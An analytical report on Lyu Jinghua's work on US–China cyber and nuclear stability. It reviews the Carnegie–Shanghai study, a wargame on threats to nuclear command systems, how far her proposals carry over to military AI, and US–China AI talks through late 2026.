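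Lyu (spelled "Lu Jinghua" in the article) and Lu Chuanying both discussed the study with the South China Morning Post. Lyu said the two countries tend to interpret each other's attacks "based on the worst assumptions" because an intruder's identity and intention are hard to establish, and that they might even blame each other for a third party's attack. Lu Chuanying thought a legal ban on cyber attacks against nuclear systems would be the best solution, but said neither side could verify it because tracing an intruder was "very hard or nearly impossible". Lyu suggested adding the subject to existing mechanisms, such as the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue and the defence hotline.

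Her suggestion leaves Lu's problem unsolved but makes verification less important, because two governments can discuss an intrusion without first proving that each has kept a promise. Lu somewhat overstated the difficulty of attribution, since investigators traced the two Russian operations. But his doubt about a ban still holds, because a government cannot trace an intruder it has not detected.

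### Would a cyber threat to NC3 really lead to nuclear use?

In a foreword to the study, Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai institutes, wrote that a state whose nuclear command came under cyber attack would feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) quote this claim and test it in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably disable their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), some that they could disable the neighbour's, some that both were true and some that neither was. The teams faced a mild crisis and then a severe one, in which the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

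No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the severe one. None of the teams that had a vulnerability but no cyber weapon did so. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, because they were unsure their own nuclear weapons would work. Nuclear use was more common among teams with a cyber weapon. In the severe crisis, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Nearly 90 per cent of all teams with the cyber weapon put their nuclear forces on alert, and many combined the cyber weapon with plans for conventional strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

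These results count against Chen's claim but support other parts of the study. Some vulnerable teams gave lower commanders authority to launch or tried to automate the decision, and the study had warned about such delegation. The results also strengthen the case for reviewing operations before they start, since the attackers were the overconfident ones. The no-intrusion pledge looks less promising, because in the severe crisis 82 per cent of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Governments may be just as reluctant to give up such a weapon.

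The game differed from a US–China crisis in important ways. The two states were equally strong, but Chinese fears arise largely from American superiority. About 71 per cent of the players were American. The vulnerable teams also learned from an intelligence report that the neighbour had access to their NC3, whereas the Chinese technicians in the radar case would find unexplained code and have to guess its purpose. The game therefore did not test the misunderstanding that most concerned Levite and colleagues.

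Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. If many sensors supply the same information, an attack on one does little harm. A few central hubs are riskier, because disabling one could blind a government and tempt its enemy to strike first. If a hub also serves conventional forces, an enemy might attack it in an ordinary battle and accidentally set off nuclear escalation. Schneider doubts that cyber operations will have the "Armageddon effects" many people fear. She is most worried about attacks that corrupt data, because operators might then distrust all the information from their systems.

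Schneider's argument is theoretical and draws mostly on American systems, but it helps in judging the study's proposals. It supports banning spoofing even if jamming remains legal, since false data is more dangerous than missing data. It also suggests that code in one radar would matter less if China had plenty of other sensors. China may not have enough yet, as Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, describe its early-warning system as still under development.

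### How the nuclear balance has changed since 2021

When the study appeared, the South China Morning Post reported that the United States had about 5,800 warheads and China about 200. The American figure appears to include retired warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at around 620, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated the usable American stockpile at about 3,700 in 2025, roughly six times China's total. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, its arsenal will be only about a quarter the size of the current American stockpile. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia.

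A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, so Chinese leaders should feel less pressure to use their weapons early. But China is also moving towards the launch-on-warning posture that the teams had hoped it would renounce. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, describes the Pentagon's view that China is seeking the ability to launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles land. China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would probably then confirm the alert. With so little time to decide, false data from a hacked radar would be more dangerous than it was in 2021.

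The teams had also assumed that the extension of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, would prevent an increase in deployed weapons for at least five years. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and SIPRI expects American deployments to rise, partly because advocates in Washington want a response to China's build-up.

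## How far does her work extend to military AI?

Judging by what is public, Lyu's work does not extend far into military AI. The only passages on AI that are easy to find under her name are a few paragraphs in the Carnegie–Shanghai study, which she wrote with six co-authors. They cover AI in nuclear command systems and contain nothing specific about AI-enabled weapons. The two institutions she joined afterwards, HD and CISS, have done much more on military AI, but neither names her in connection with that work.

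### AI in the Carnegie–Shanghai study

Levite and colleagues expected AI to make nuclear command systems (NC3) harder to understand. These systems already mix old and new components that engineers have patched together over many years, so even the few people with clearance to see them struggle to find all their weak points. States are now adding AI to their early-warning, reconnaissance and command systems. A machine-learning program derives its rules from data, and often nobody can fully explain how it reached a result. Both operators and their adversaries may therefore understand NC3 less well. An intruder who misunderstands a system is more likely to damage its nuclear functions by accident.

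AI could also cause more false alarms and misdiagnosed faults. In one of the study's scenarios, a government that fears hackers mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Levite and colleagues wrote that this would become more likely as AI entered NC3, but did not spell out why. The radar near Taiwan illustrates a possible reason. Suppose its software used AI to interpret radar signals and suddenly reported incoming missiles. The technicians would have to work out whether the missiles were real, the software had made a mistake or an intruder had altered the data. If they could not trace how the software reached its conclusion, they would struggle to rule out an intruder in the few minutes available.

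A government that fears a cyber attack could stop its orders getting through might hand more of its analysis and decision-making to AI. Levite and colleagues compared this with "Dead Hand", a system that Moscow developed around 1980 to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances. Such a system protects a state against losing its commanders, but it removes the people who might notice a false alarm. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues offers some evidence that fear of cyber attack encourages automation, since some teams that learned of a weakness in their NC3 tried to automate the launch decision.

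Together, these effects could form a loop in which a government that distrusts its NC3 adds AI, understands the system less and then trusts it even less. The study contains no measure designed to break that loop. Its authors asked both governments to recognise that AI would cause alarm, and warned against putting it into warning and command systems without great care.

Lyu's co-author Lu Chuanying has since worked more visibly on AI than she has. Lu was on the panel for a Brookings webinar on the United States and China, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), and contributed an essay on human-level AI to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS collection. Searches for Lyu's name in English and Chinese found no article, event or participant list on AI. Her profiles at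 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace list her subjects as cyber security, Asia-Pacific security, Chinese defence policy and military relations.

### HD's draft code of conduct

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) spent two years consulting Chinese, American, European and Latin American experts on limits for military AI, and produced a draft code of conduct. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes the participants as academics and former officials. They had backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law, and some had attended United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. HD wanted a private setting where they could depart from their countries' public positions, and it hoped to find common ground before AI-enabled systems became too widespread for limits to be practical.

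The experts' agreement appears modest. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, they agreed that "considering restrictions" like those in the code could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of escalation. An expert could accept this and still oppose the restrictions themselves. HD's public summaries do not list the restrictions or the points on which the experts differed, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much the Chinese and American participants had in common. The summaries also give no dates, so it is unclear whether the consultation overlapped with Lyu's time at HD.

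Any such code has to define the weapons it covers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that neither the United Nations nor Track II talks have produced a useful definition. They blame a shortage of technical experts and a reliance on extreme thresholds such as "full autonomy", which exclude most weapons now in use. They would instead apply extra oversight to any system that meets two conditions:

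- It cannot work without machine learning, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or behaving unpredictably in unfamiliar places.
- It helps to decide on the use of lethal force, even if it only advises a human commander.

HD avoided the extreme thresholds by discussing systems with "significant AI components", and included people who had designed weapons. But "significant" is vague, so a government could argue that the term doesn't cover its own weapons.

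### The talks between China and Europe

In 2024 and 2025, HD and CISS held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. Because these were not US–China talks, they show what Lyu's institutions were pursuing but not what Americans would accept.

The experts worked through two scenarios, which the Center for International Security and Strategy describes in outline. In the first, an AI system that advises commanders at sea misidentifies civilian vessels. They discussed how poor training data could cause the error, and how an incident might escalate because agencies and countries had no standard way of contacting each other. In the second, an AI-enabled weapon on land causes unintended harm in a conflict zone. The difficulty was deciding whether the designers, the operators or the people overseeing them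 were responsible.

The experts wanted to introduce CBMs in phases. Governments would prioritize technical problems, such as biased or unreliable algorithms, and try to understand each other's technical approaches. They would also exchange information about risks to respond quickly to incidents and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The published summary does not specify what would count as an incident or who would report it.

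In a recommendation more specific to AI, the experts proposed slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people had time to judge and intervene. They acknowledged that an emergency might leave too little time for careful review. They also suggested inviting defence and foreign policy officials to future rounds as observers, which would move the talks closer to Track 1.5.

### Which of Lyu's cyber measures would work for AI weapons?

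Lyu does not appear to have applied her cyber proposals to AI weapons. The following comparison is analysis, not her view.

Most of her proposals help one government find out what another is doing and why. If Chinese technicians found American code in their radar, Beijing could ask Washington what it was for. Washington would know, though Beijing might doubt its answer. But when an AI weapon fires by mistake, its own government may not know why. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Engineers may miss such a flaw in testing and struggle to explain it afterwards. A system's performance can also deteriorate after deployment.

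Speed is the other difficulty. An AI system guarding a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. If the other side's system did the same, the two could exchange fire before anyone could make a phone call.

A hotline would therefore be too late to prevent the first exchange, but it could help prevent another. A caller could explain that the firing was unintended and promise to withdraw the weapons involved. This is in one way easier than discussing a cyber operation, because the other side has already seen the attack, so the caller reveals less by admitting it. But a government that attacked deliberately could also blame a malfunction. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of CISS warns that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

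Advance notice would work for things the other side can see. China could announce an exercise with uncrewed ships and invite American observers, as the 2014 memorandum on major military activities already allows for other forces. The observers would learn how the ships behaved that day, but less about how they would behave in a crisis, because a software update can change a weapon without changing its appearance. Some drones can also switch between attacking only with human approval and attacking on their own.

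The joint study suggested another existing arrangement, the 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, as a basis for discussing conduct in cyberspace. These rules suit uncrewed ships and aircraft better than they suit cyber operations, because each side can see whether the other is complying. Engineers could program a drone to keep a minimum distance from foreign ships without any need for consultation. This would fail if the drone did not recognise a ship or mistook it for something else.

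Lyu's list of forbidden targets has a similar weakness. A ban on attacking power stations restrains a commander who might otherwise order such an attack, but it does not prevent a targeting model from misidentifying a power station as a military base. For AI weapons, a ban would need to come with tests showing that the system can recognise what it must not attack.

**Tabletop exercises** transfer best to military AI, because they take place before a crisis and do not depend on fast communication. Experts in the China–Europe talks have already discussed AI accidents this way. American and Chinese participants could decide what one side should tell the other when it calls after an accident, and what evidence would make a claim of malfunction believable. The exercises would need engineers, since former officers and diplomats may not know how these systems tend to fail.

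Lyu's cyber proposals mostly left out the measures best suited to faults inside a weapon, such as testing it in unfamiliar conditions and limiting when it may fire without human approval. However, waiting for approval could be fatal to a ship under missile attack, and neither government could easily check that the other's software still required it. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person giving it trusts the machine too readily. For AI weapons, then, agreements the two militaries reach before a crisis matter more than their ability to talk during one.

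### US–China talks on AI by late 2026

The longest-running unofficial channel devoted to the subject is between Brookings and CISS, and it had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The American participants produced Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and the Chinese participants published their own versions. Such work is slow but necessary, because two governments could agree to keep a weapon under "human control" and mean different things by it.

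Two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed the dialogue's value in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman, a former official, said that governments have little time to study every issue in depth, and that Track II lets experts explore possible agreements that either government can still disown. Hass said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden progress. Both were judging their own work, and neither identified a government decision that came from it.

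Official talks have been less regular. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Hass called "shambolic" because the two sides expected different agendas. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI.

Some Chinese experts did not want that dialogue to take on military questions too quickly. Sun Chenghao of CISS argued in the same collection as Xiao that the two countries should build on their agreement about nuclear weapons before "rushing into substantive military dialogues", because distrust was too great and verification too difficult. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in NC3 was unrealistic and proposed looking for specific red lines instead. Sun also suggested that governments could extend the principle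 of human control to other strategic weapons, and that Track II experts could begin by working out which ones. Sun's position is close to the Chinese position in the Carnegie–Shanghai talks, that trust must come before concrete military questions, although Sun would let unofficial experts start on some of them sooner.

Economic officials led the talks that followed. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold another round in November and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*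 (2026) reported that by 11 November Bessent was describing the dialogue as launched.

Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its AI models. This resembles the hotline Lyu proposed for cyber crises and leaves similar questions open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

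There is no clear sign that military AI was on the agenda of these talks. The two militaries' crisis communication group met separately in early November. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) includes a Chinese defence ministry statement that mentions avoiding miscalculation but not AI.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US government announced that both believed humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. The word "major" may exclude a patrol drone's decision to return fire, which could start a crisis.
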